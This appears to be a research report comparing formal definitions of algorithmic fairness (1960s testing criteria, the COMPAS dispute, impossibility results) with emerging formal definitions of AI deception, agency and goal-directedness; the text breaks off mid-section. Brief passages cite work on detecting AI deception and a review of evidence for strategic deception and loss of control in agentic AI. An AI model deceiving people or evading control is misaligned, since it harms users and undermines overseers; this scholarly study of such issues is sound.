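# Algorithmic Fairness Definitions as a Precedent for Formal Definitions of Deception, Agency and Goal-Directedness

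## What it means to define a disputed concept formally

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science and statistics that studies whether automated predictions treat groups of people justly, for instance when a judge considers how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, or a bank considers how likely a borrower is to default. Between 2016 and 2020 its researchers wrote dozens of formal definitions of fairness. A formal definition is a mathematical condition or quantity that someone proposes as the meaning or measure of a concept. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) tried to catalogue these definitions in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* and complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". They warned that any definition of fairness puts social goals into mathematical form, and that the mathematics means little apart from the setting in which people use it.

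Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have since taken up the same kind of work on deception, goal-directedness (roughly, acting so as to bring about some outcome) and agency (roughly, acting for reasons). They want formal definitions because a system that deceives people, or competently pursues a goal its designers did not foresee, could do great harm. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) hoped that a formal theory of agents would help designers avoid unsafe systems. An exact condition can also be built directly into software. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) turned a definition of deception into an automatic check that kept an artificial player in two simple games from learning deceptive strategies.

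Formal definitions of fairness are older than those of deception or agency, and courts, hospitals and critics have had time to try them out. Their history is limited evidence about what to expect from the newer definitions. How well that evidence applies depends on what kind of concept each field is trying to define.

### Contested concepts

A contested concept, in the broad sense, is one whose correct application people dispute even when they agree on the facts of a case. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) opens with the example of a painting. Two people may disagree over whether it is in oils or in tempera, but they agree on what the words mean and can settle the question by looking at the paint. If they disagree over whether it is a work of art, they may know all the same things about the canvas and still dispute the proper use of "work of art".

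Gallie wanted to show that such disputes can go on forever without anybody being muddled or dishonest. He imagined a sport, something like skittles, with no points, no judges and no end of season. One team relies on speed, another on direction, others on swerve or spin, and the "champions" are whichever side plays the game best. Every team has to bowl with some speed and some direction, so the supporters differ only over how much each quality counts, and they sincerely believe that their own side has the balance right. Gallie noted that, unlike scientists choosing between rival hypotheses, the supporters have no shared method for settling their dispute.

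From this he drew a set of conditions for an essentially contested concept. It names a valued achievement with several parts, which people can rank differently without contradicting themselves. What counts as achieving it can shift with circumstances in ways nobody can predict. Each party must also know that others contest its use of the word, and have some grasp of their criteria.

Gallie then raised the objection that the teams might be playing different games, and that "champions" might be a confusing word for several concepts that only need separate names. In response, he added two more conditions. All parties must trace their use back to a common exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their rivalry sustains or improves on the exemplar's achievement.

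For anyone writing formal definitions, that objection is the important part. Gallie found two ideas in social justice, one of his live examples. The first is that people should get what they merit, and the second is that everyone who cooperates should have the means to a worthwhile life. If people who disagree about fairness have only confused two concepts, a mathematician can end the dispute by naming each one separately. If they are disputing a single inherited concept, separate names will make clear exactly what they disagree about but won't resolve the disagreement.

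Deception, goal-directedness and agency fit Gallie's strict account badly, since rival parties do not compete to be recognised as the true deceivers, but they are still contested in the broad sense. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) treats unfair algorithms and unsafe AI as parts of one problem, and describes whether machines can really have goals and intentions as "heavily disputed". The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks they can, because attributing goals and intentions to them is the most useful way to understand what they do. A critic can agree with every observation about a machine's behaviour and still deny that it has a mind.

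### Stipulating, capturing and measuring

Gallie wrote that a philosopher faced with a contested term might discover a meaning that everyone will accept, propose one for the disputants to adopt, or explain why the dispute has to continue. Someone who gives a formula for "fair" could be attempting any of these, and a reader cannot tell which from the formula.

The easiest way to define a term is to propose a meaning for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) describes a stipulative definition as one that gives a term a meaning without any commitment to how people used it before. If we define a "raimex" as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, then every raimex must be rational, and no example can show otherwise. A descriptive definition has to fit existing usage, so a counterexample counts against it. Anyone who claims to have captured a concept has to meet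 this requirement.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for some purpose. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, lists his four criteria for the replacement: exactness, similarity to the old concept, fruitfulness in further theory, and simplicity. All four come in degrees, and a replacement can be less similar to the old concept if it does better on the other criteria. For example, biologists departed from ordinary usage when they stopped classing whales as fish, and they got a better concept.

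Peter Strawson, another philosopher, objected that to replace a concept in this way is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once someone states them exactly. That is a good answer for whales, but it seems much weaker for fairness. A defendant can call a court's software unfair without having been misled by vague language, and a definition that leaves out the complaint leaves out what people wanted defined.

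A disputed concept is also harder to measure, because people don't agree on what is being measured. They do agree on what height is, though someone still has to decide whether shoes count and whether standing height is the right quantity for a person who uses a wheelchair. After that, a ruler can give the wrong height without casting doubt on the idea of height. There is no settled idea of goal-directedness to check a measurement against. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines it as how much better an observer predicts a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. A reader can accept the calculation and still question whether the result is goal-directedness.

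### Construct validity

Social scientists have long dealt with this difficulty under the name construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea into the debate about algorithms. In the paper's terms, a construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness, and an operationalization is the procedure that produces a number for it from things people can observe. Every such procedure rests on assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach trace many of the harms of unfair software to a mismatch between the construct and its operationalization.

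They divide construct validity into seven aspects, which are easiest to follow in one of their own examples, the use of income to measure socioeconomic status:

- Face validity is whether the numbers look plausible. They do: a chief executive comes out above a barista.
- Content validity is whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Income leaves out wealth and education, so an artist with a fortune and a small income comes out too low.
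- Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct that researchers have already validated.
- Discriminant validity is the absence of accidental agreement with something else. A measure of status that tracked gender perfectly would fail.
- Predictive validity is whether the numbers predict related facts that did not go into them, such as what people buy.
- Hypothesis validity is whether they bear out what researchers have good reason to believe about the construct, such as the link between low status and poor health. Wealthy students with little income and excellent health spoil the pattern somewhat.
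- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the numbers, and whether they can accept it.

The last of these sounds the least like measurement, but school districts in the United States learned about it when they rated teachers with statistical models built on changes in pupils' test scores, and some teachers responded by teaching to the test. The models also lacked reliability, a more basic property than validity. A reliable model gives similar answers when nothing relevant has changed. Tim Clifford, a respected New York City teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

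Jacobs and Wallach hold that validity is always a matter of degree. They also hold that fairness is essentially contested in Gallie's sense, and that most disputes over fairness formulas are about values that the mathematics hides from the people affected. This is persuasive where two formulas protect different interests, but their own examples include problems that don't depend on values. Arrests are a poor record of crime because police arrest innocent people and miss guilty ones.

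Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extended the approach to generative AI. They distinguish four things: the background concept, with all its competing meanings; the systematized concept, which is one explicit definition; the instrument that applies the definition; and the measurements it produces. A formal definition is a systematized concept. Separating it from the instrument lets people who cannot judge the code debate the definition.

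The same worries already apply to tests of dangerous behaviour in AI. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies on construct validity, content validity and external validity (whether a finding holds outside the test). Of the eight properties they examined, strategic deception, defined as systematically trying to cause a false belief in another to achieve some outcome, had the broadest evidence. They still judged it only "weakly plausible", partly because the models might have been matching patterns under artificial prompts. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, so the verdict is a better guide to the quality of the tests than to what current models do.

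### The vocabulary of error

Most fairness definitions compare simple fractions. Suppose a court has software that flags defendants as likely to be arrested again within two years, and the court later learns who was. The new arrest is the target label, the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict. The target label often stands in for the outcome people care about, which here is crime. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the recorded outcome.

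| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, with the outcome | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, without the outcome | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, with the outcome | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, without the outcome | 400 | 760 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Share of flagged people with the outcome | 0.80 | 0.80 |
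| False negative rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Predictive parity holds when the same share of flagged people has the outcome in every group. The software meets this definition, since 400 out of 500 and 160 out of 200 are both 0.8. The false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the software does not flag, is 0.2 in both groups.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the software flags. In Group A that is 100 people out of 500, or 0.20. In Group B it is 40 out of 800, or 0.05. A defendant who will not be arrested again is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B. Error-rate balance requires both error rates to be equal across groups, so the software does not meet this definition.

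Mitchell and colleagues connect these criteria with different points of view. Error rates group people by what later happened to them, which is how a defendant who stays out of trouble would want to be grouped. Predictive parity groups them by the software's output, which is what a judge has to go on before the outcome is known. Both criteria seem reasonable, but researchers have proved that they cannot in general both hold when base rates differ.

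Many systems produce a score instead of a flag. Calibration within groups means that, in every group, a share z of the people who score z have the outcome. It is stricter than predictive parity because it also covers people who are not flagged. Suppose the software gives 0.8 to everyone it flags and 0.2 to everyone else. In Group A the lower score is correct, since 100 of the 500 unflagged people have the outcome. In Group B only 40 of 800 do, a share of 0.05, so the scores there are not calibrated even though predictive parity holds. The developers could fix this by giving the unflagged people in Group B a score of 0.05, which would not change any flags or either group's false positive rate.

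Any fault in the target label affects all of these fractions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if police are quicker to arrest members of one group after a crime, the data will make that group look more criminal. Police might be overlooking conduct in Group B that they arrest people for in Group A, and the table would look the same.

### Four questions for a formal definition

A definition can be mathematically sound and still do nobody any good. These questions help to find out whether it has:

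1. Did the definition yield a result that nobody could see without it?
2. Did it separate things that people had confused?
3. Did it predict anything that someone later checked?
4. Can a system or an argument satisfy it while missing the concept?

Carnap's work on confirmation, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, is a fair test case from outside software. Carnap distinguished two meanings of "confirms". Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H absolutely if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some fixed threshold, say 0.9. It confirms H incrementally if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H before the evidence. A test result that raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.01 to 0.05 confirms the diagnosis incrementally but not absolutely. A result that lowers the probability of a theory from 0.99 to 0.95 confirms the theory absolutely but not incrementally.

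The definition does very well on the second question. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several innocent-looking assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap could explain why. Some of the assumptions are about absolute confirmation and others are about incremental confirmation, and mixing them produces the absurd conclusion. That diagnosis would have been hard to make so exactly without the formulas, so the answer to the first question is also yes. The definition has a weaker record on prediction, because Carnap recovered patterns of inference that scientists and statisticians already used rather than forecasting something that turned out to be true.

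The fourth question exposes a weakness in the formulas. They accept any probabilities that obey the rules of arithmetic, so tea leaves can confirm the outbreak of a war for a person whose probabilities are strange enough. Modern followers of this approach require the probabilities to be those of an ideally rational agent, but much of the difficulty then lies in defining "rational".

Most formal definitions of a contested concept probably have some gap of this kind. How much the gap matters in practice depends on how easily someone can exploit it and whether anyone has a reason to. A philosopher gains nothing by adopting absurd probabilities, but a company whose software meets one fairness definition and fails another benefits from quoting the one it meets. A developer who wants its model to count as honest has a similar incentive.

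## Fairness in educational and employment testing, 1966 to 1976

Researchers first tried to define fairness mathematically after the United States passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI prohibited racial discrimination by public bodies that receive federal money, including universities, and Title VII prohibited it in firms with 15 or more employees. Colleges and employers both relied on standardized tests, and people wanted to know whether the tests discriminated in ways that had just become illegal. In 1964 an Illinois examiner found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant, because its five-minute screening test made no allowance for unequal backgrounds. The state's Supreme Court then found that Myart had passed the test, and declined to rule on whether it was fair.

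Psychologists took up the question of how to define a fair test. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) lists sixteen criteria from 1966 to 1976, several of which match definitions that computer scientists wrote forty years later.

In the formulas below, R is a person's test score, Y is how well the person later does at college or work, and A is the person's group. A college admits people whose scores reach a cut-off r*, and a student succeeds if Y reaches a pass mark y*.

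### Equal predictions or equal shares

T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, gave the first formal definition of test bias in 1966. It starts from the regression line, which gives the average later performance of people at each test score. A college that uses one line for everybody will make some wrong predictions about individuals. Cleary called the test biased only if the errors for some group run consistently in one direction. An unbiased test therefore satisfies

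E(Y | R = r, A = a) = E(Y | R = r)

for every score r and every group a, where E stands for the average. Two applicants with the same score can expect the same grades, whatever their groups.

The modern criterion closest to Cleary's is sufficiency, which holds when a person's group gives no information about the outcome beyond what the score gives. Calibration within groups is a stricter form of sufficiency. Cleary's criterion and sufficiency coincide if scores and grades follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two variables).

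Cleary applied the definition to three state-supported colleges, comparing students' SAT scores with their grades. Cleary identified Black students from an admissions office's records, a list from the NAACP, and class photographs. The study found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades, which by Cleary's definition is an error in their favour.

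Robert Thorndike, another psychologist, objected in 1971 that this whole approach treats the later grades as a perfectly relevant and unbiased measure. Thorndike also thought that fairness belonged to the way a college uses a test, and not to the test itself. Even if one regression line fits both groups, a single cut-off can admit far fewer people from the lower-scoring group than could have succeeded. Thorndike wanted admissions to be proportional to success, so that the ratio

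P(R ≥ r*ₐ | A = a) / P(Y ≥ y* | A = a)

is the same for every group. If half of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their admission rates should stand in the ratio 50 to 80. The cut-off r*ₐ carries a subscript because each group may need its own. Hutchinson and Mitchell could find no modern fairness criterion that corresponds to this one.

### Equal chances for people who would succeed

Thorndike's ratio counts how many people get in, but not whether they are the ones who would succeed. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, dealt with this by looking only at applicants who would succeed if admitted, and requiring that they have the same chance of admission in every group:

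P(R ≥ r*ₐ | Y ≥ y*, A = a) is the same for every a.

Cole called this the equal opportunity model. It is identical to the "equality of opportunity" that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed for machine learning in 2016, and it requires equal false negative rates.

Cole applied different definitions of fairness to the same applicants and test at an imaginary college. The college had 100 places and 500 applicants, 100 of them from a minority group. About 31% of the minority applicants would succeed, against 50% of the majority. One regression line fitted both groups, so the test met Cleary's criterion, and it was fair by that criterion to choose the applicants with the best predicted grades. The college then admitted 4.5% of the minority group and 23.9% of the majority. Under Thorndike's criterion it admitted 13.3% and 21.6%, and under Cole's own it admitted 16.4% and about 20.9%.

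The difference grows when a test predicts badly for one group. Predictions for that group then bunch around its average, so if the average is low, hardly anybody gets a high predicted grade. In one of Cole's cases, a college selecting by predicted grades would admit no minority applicants, though 15.9% of them could have succeeded. Cole's criterion would make the college admit more people from a group that its test predicts badly, on the principle that applicants should not be disadvantaged by a poor test. Under this criterion, the share of admitted students who would succeed fell moderately, with the largest drops from 88% to 81% and from 81% to 75%.

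The earlier two-group table can describe college admissions if "flagged" means "admitted" and the outcome is success. Thorndike's criterion holds because the college admits as many people from each group as would succeed (500 in Group A, 200 in Group B). Cole's also holds because the college admits 80% of those who would succeed in each group. Yet the false positive rates differ, with applicants who would fail four times as likely to be admitted from Group A. In a courtroom, Group A would have reason to complain about this difference. At a college, the complaint might come from Group B, whose weaker applicants get fewer chances to try, or from Group A, if failing leaves students in debt. The formulas are the same in both settings, but whether a false positive is a harm depends on how the decision affects people.

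### How the criteria conflict

Cleary's definition is about errors of prediction and Thorndike's is about shares of people, so it is hard to see how they are related. In 1971 Richard Darlington made them comparable by restating both as conditions on correlations. Here ρ(A,R) is the correlation between group and test score, ρ(A,Y) between group and later performance, and ρ(R,Y) between score and performance. Darlington gave four possible conditions for a fair test. The third column below shows the ρ(A,R) that each condition allows if ρ(A,Y) is 0.2 and ρ(R,Y) is 0.5.

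| Condition | Formula | Permitted ρ(A,R) | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cleary) | ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y) | 0.40 | Sufficiency |
| 2 (Thorndike) | ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) | 0.20 | None |
| 3 | ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y) | 0.10 | Error-rate balance |
| 4 | ρ(A,R) = 0 | 0 | Demographic parity (equal selection rates) |

Condition 1 requires that group and performance be uncorrelated among people with the same score, and condition 3 requires that group and score be uncorrelated among people who perform equally well. Cole later noted that the equal opportunity model satisfies condition 3. The conditions match their modern counterparts exactly only when the variables are normally distributed.

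From the first two rows, conditions 1 and 2 can both hold only if ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y) equals ρ(A,Y). This requires either that ρ(R,Y) is 1, so the test predicts perfectly, or that ρ(A,Y) is 0, so performance is uncorrelated with group. The same two exceptions apply to conditions 1 and 3, and they reappear in the impossibility theorems of 2016. In the two-group table, group has a correlation of 0.31 with both admission and success, so condition 2 holds exactly. The correlation with admission would have to be 0.45 to satisfy condition 1 and 0.22 to satisfy condition 3.

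Darlington's algebra also showed that under Cleary's criterion, the worse a test predicts performance, the more it may track group membership and still count as fair. If ρ(R,Y) falls to 0.25, condition 1 requires a correlation of 0.8 between score and group. Below 0.2 it requires a correlation greater than 1, so no test can meet it. I doubt anyone would have guessed this from the verbal definition.

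Darlington concluded that colleges should stop looking for a fair test and decide openly how much they value admitting members of a group. A college that values this as much as k extra points of performance should choose applicants accordingly. In Cole's example, a college that sets k at half a point admits 20% of each group.

Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick found a different problem in 1976. If it is fair to accept people in proportion to those who would succeed, it should also be fair to reject people in proportion to those who would fail. Suppose that 50% of one group and 20% of another would succeed, and that the college has half as many places as there are people who would succeed. Thorndike's criterion gives admission rates of 25% and 10%. The college then rejects 75% of the first group, where 50% would fail, and 90% of the second, where 80% would fail. The ratio of rejections to people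 who would fail is 1.5 in the first group and 1.125 in the second, so the decision meets Thorndike's criterion but not the version for rejections. Petersen and Novick showed that both versions can hold only if every group has the same success rate or each group's admission rate equals its success rate. The two-group table meets both because its admission rates happen to equal its success rates.

Petersen and Novick also considered Cole's criterion together with its counterpart for people who would fail. Machine-learning researchers now call this pair equalized odds, or error-rate balance. Petersen and Novick rejected it, partly because they thought it required equal base rates, but Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this is a mistake. If the college in the two-group table admits 160 of the 800 Group B applicants who would fail, instead of 40, both error rates are 0.20 in both groups,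 although the base rates are still 0.50 and 0.20. Predictive parity, a criterion that Robert Linn introduced in 1973 without recommending it, no longer holds, because only half of Group B's admitted students now succeed, compared with 80% of Group A's.

They proposed dropping group parity and choosing the policy with the greatest expected utility, counting the reduction of disadvantage as a benefit. The dispute is then over how large that benefit is.

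### What courts and test makers used

Employment law had meanwhile developed a simpler test. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed people to challenge hiring practices that harmed a protected group even if the employer had not intended the harm. To define how much harm was enough, a California advisory committee on testing set a threshold of 80% in 1972, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to *An Analysis of the EEOC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, the federal council behind the rule was responsible for removing inconsistencies among the agencies that enforced equal-opportunity law.

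Under the four-fifths rule, which is still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an enforcement agency divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and generally treats a result below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The two-group college would fall below that threshold, since 0.20 / 0.50 is 0.4. But Camilli (2006) explains in *Test fairness* that adverse impact is only the first step in a case. The employer can still win by showing that the test is job-related and necessary for the business, unless it has refused an alternative with less impact. Courts have also not applied the 80% figure rigidly. The rule therefore determines when an employer has to give an explanation, but not whether the employer was fair.

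Test makers turned to the fairness of individual questions. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman called a question unbiased if people of the same ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. This idea developed into differential item functioning, which test designers still use. The best available measure of ability is often the score on the whole test, which makes the method easy to apply, but the method will then miss unfairness that most of the questions share.

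Cleary's criterion also survived. Camilli describes it as widely accepted among psychologists. In standards issued in 1999, three American professional bodies told researchers who study prediction across groups to compare the groups' regression equations. They also accepted that fairness has different definitions in different social and political circumstances.

### Why the debate faded

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to fairness, after which work on formal definitions seems to have almost stopped. Looking back in 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky called the results "ultimately disappointing" and noted that nobody had found an agreed way to tell whether a test is fair.

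Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the competing criteria left people without a clear way to choose. That is surely part of why this research declined, but the dates don't fit very well. Darlington showed in 1971 that the criteria conflict, and by 1973 Flaugher had set out four rival models in nontechnical language in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*. Researchers kept proposing criteria for another three years, so the conflict at first led to more work.

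By 1976, testing specialists had come to see the conflict between fairness criteria as a disagreement about values. Thorndike wrote that judgments of fair use depend on a person's values, Linn asked for the values in the models to be made explicit, and John Hunter and Frank Schmidt tied the criteria to ethical positions such as individualism and proportional representation. Specialists in mental measurement have no special authority to choose between these positions, and another formula would not have settled the choice.

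Hutchinson and Mitchell also think the work lost touch with what law and politics needed. The four-fifths rule, which does not draw on Cleary, Thorndike or Cole, fits their view. But the cause could instead be disagreement among the experts, since an agency that wanted to adopt a criterion in the 1970s would have found no consensus on which one.

From 1981 the US Employment Service ranked job applicants within their own ethnic group, until Congress banned the practice in 1991. Thorndike's and Cole's criteria usually need different cut-offs for different groups, so the ban made them hard to use in hiring. This helps to explain why nobody revived them for that purpose, but not why discussion of them stopped after 1976.

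Institutional convenience deserves more weight than it gets as an explanation for the survival of Cleary's definition. Cole wrote that selection by predicted performance was already the most common procedure, and it suited institutions that wanted successful students. It was also fair under Cleary's definition. When theorists failed to agree on a replacement, colleges could continue as before and cite a respectable criterion.

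### What researchers knew when they began again

By 2018, Mitchell and colleagues had noted in their catalogue that the machine-learning debate resembled work psychologists had done since the 1960s, and Hutchinson and Mitchell had matched the old criteria to the new ones.

It's harder to say whether researchers in 2016 knew the older testing literature. "Equality of opportunity" is nearly Cole's own name for the same criterion, but the phrase was common in politics long before either paper, so the resemblance doesn't show borrowing. The researchers seem to have mostly rediscovered the criteria that follow naturally from a table of correct and incorrect predictions. Thorndike's ratio was one of the best-known criteria of the 1970s but has no modern counterpart, and Hutchinson and Mitchell found no machine-learning version of differential item functioning. Researchers working from the old literature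 would probably have adopted both.

Computer scientists borrowed the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim (2024) describe them citing it as a measure of legal compliance, and Watkins and Chen (2024) trace how fairness software turned the rule into a metric that conflicts with its legal meaning.

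## The COMPAS dispute and the impossibility theorems

In 2016 the conflict between fairness criteria came up again over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which American courts were already using. Northpointe's software estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when the jail booked them, and COMPAS turned the answers into scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

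### What ProPublica found

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Its journalists obtained scores for all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They looked them up in public court and jail records, and counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a recidivist (someone who reoffends). Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count.

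ProPublica calculated the error rates for the 7,214 people with two years of records, treating a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Its counts for Black and white defendants were as follows:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| With a new arrest | 1,901 | 966 |
| Without a new arrest | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Flagged | 2,174 | 854 |
| Flagged, with a new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
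| Flagged, without a new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Base rate | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| False positive rate | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| False negative rate | 0.28 | 0.48 |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants with a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, it had given a low score to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. Counting only high scores as flags lowers the false positive rates to 16% and 5%, but raises the ratio between them from about 2 to about 3. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex who had similar criminal records before and after being scored.

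According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica mistakenly included too many people with new arrests in its data set, which raised the two-year rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. It does change the base rates and the share of flagged people who had a new arrest. ProPublica's headline finding therefore still holds, but the figures its critics relied on should be treated as approximate.

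### The replies from Northpointe and from testing specialists

Northpointe answered that COMPAS was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both races. About 60% of flagged defendants were arrested again, whether they were Black or white, a property called predictive parity. ProPublica quoted the company as calling the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

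A second reply came from Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers outside the company who said they were not advocating for COMPAS. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (September 2016), they argued that ProPublica had ignored the accepted standards for detecting bias in educational and psychological tests. Using essentially Cleary's 1966 method, they checked whether people with the same score were rearrested at the same rate in each group.

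White and Black defendants with similar COMPAS scores were rearrested at roughly the same rates. In the sample of 5,278 people, 29% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants with low scores had a new arrest, compared with 53% and 56% for medium scores and 73% and 75% for high scores. Race made no statistically significant difference to the prediction of a new arrest once the COMPAS score was taken into account.

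Flores and colleagues raised several other objections of varying quality. They were right that ProPublica relied too heavily on a statistical result that narrowly missed the usual significance threshold despite a sample of over 10,000 people. They also pointed out that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scores for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. This is a better objection to Broward County, which was using the scores on defendants awaiting trial, than to ProPublica.

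Flores and colleagues also objected to combining three risk levels into two, and recomputed the error rates at both possible cut-offs. When medium scores counted as flags, the false positive rates were 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. When only high scores counted, they were 14% and 5%. They described this as a somewhat different pattern of results. The rates were indeed lower at the higher cut-off, but the gap that ProPublica reported appears in both tables.

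ProPublica replied that Northpointe had considered bias from a judge's point of view, and that a defendant has a different interest. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

Both sides used true statistics that were easy to confuse. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45% of "black, higher risk defendants". Those 805 people were actually 45% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested, and 37% of the Black defendants flagged as higher risk. For white defendants, the corresponding figures were 23% and 41%. So a flag was slightly more likely to be wrong for a white defendant, but among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged.

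Northpointe's defence of COMPAS on race also did not extend to sex. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. By the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS on race, the score was therefore unfair to women. The company sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why the two criteria conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that this was not a coincidence. She gave an equation that links the quantities the two sides relied on. The equation follows from counting the flagged people in one group in two ways.

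Suppose a group has N people and a base rate of p. Let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The software correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) of the Np people with the outcome and mistakenly flags N(1 − p)FPR of the N(1 − p) people without it.

By the definition of PPV, the ratio of mistaken flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

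(1 − p)FPR / (p(1 − FNR)) = (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both, and only p/(1 − p), the odds of having the outcome, can differ. The ratio of the groups' false positive rates then equals the ratio of their odds.

The two-group table at the beginning of the report satisfies this identity. PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, so the last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8. The base-rate odds are 0.5/0.5 = 1 in Group A and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in Group B. The false positive rates are therefore 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in Group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 in Group B. No software design could remove this fourfold gap without changing the base rates, PPV or FNR.

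The equation also allows predictive parity and error-rate balance to hold together when base rates differ, provided PPV is 1 in both groups. The middle factor is then zero, so both false positive rates are zero, and the false negative rates can be equal. This requires a system that never flags anybody by mistake, even if it overlooks many people, and courts have no such system.

Chouldechova listed three ways to adjust a flag when base rates differ. The first keeps PPV and the false positive rates equal and lets the false negative rates differ. On the Broward data, this would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 0.28 to about 0.7, a large loss of accuracy. The second keeps PPV and the false negative rates equal, which leaves the false positive gap that ProPublica objected to. The third equalises both error rates and lets PPV differ, for instance by setting a different cut-off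 for each race. Chouldechova thought this option might be preferable in some cases. Giving Black defendants the white defendants' error rates would make their PPV about 0.70, against 0.59 for white defendants.

The equation concerns equal PPV, which is a different criterion from equal rates of new arrest at each score. The first version of Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) stated that the second implies the first, and the 2017 version corrected this. A flag covers several scores, and one group may have more of the higher ones. In the sample that Flores and colleagues used, 46% of flagged Black defendants had a high score rather than a medium one, compared with 32% of flagged white defendants. This is why PPV differed by six points (0.65 for Black defendants and 0.59 for white defendants), although the rates of new arrest within the medium and high categories differed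 by only two or three.

Chouldechova also worked out how unequal error rates could affect sentences. If a court gives flagged defendants the longest sentence allowed for their offence and everybody else the shortest, then among people who would not reoffend, Black defendants get longer sentences on average than white defendants. The gap equals the difference between the longest and shortest sentences times the difference between the two groups' false positive rates. If the choice is between jail and no jail, and the court jails those who are flagged, a Black defendant who would not reoffend is 1.9 times as likely to go to jail as a white one. Chouldechova applied sentence ranges from Pennsylvania's guidelines to the Broward defendants and found longer average sentences for Black defendants at every level of offence except the most serious, where there were few cases. This was true both of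 people who reoffended and of people who did not.

Longer criminal records explain only part of the difference in false positive rates. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result is about flags. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar one for scores, which avoids arguments over where to put the cut-off. They set out three conditions:

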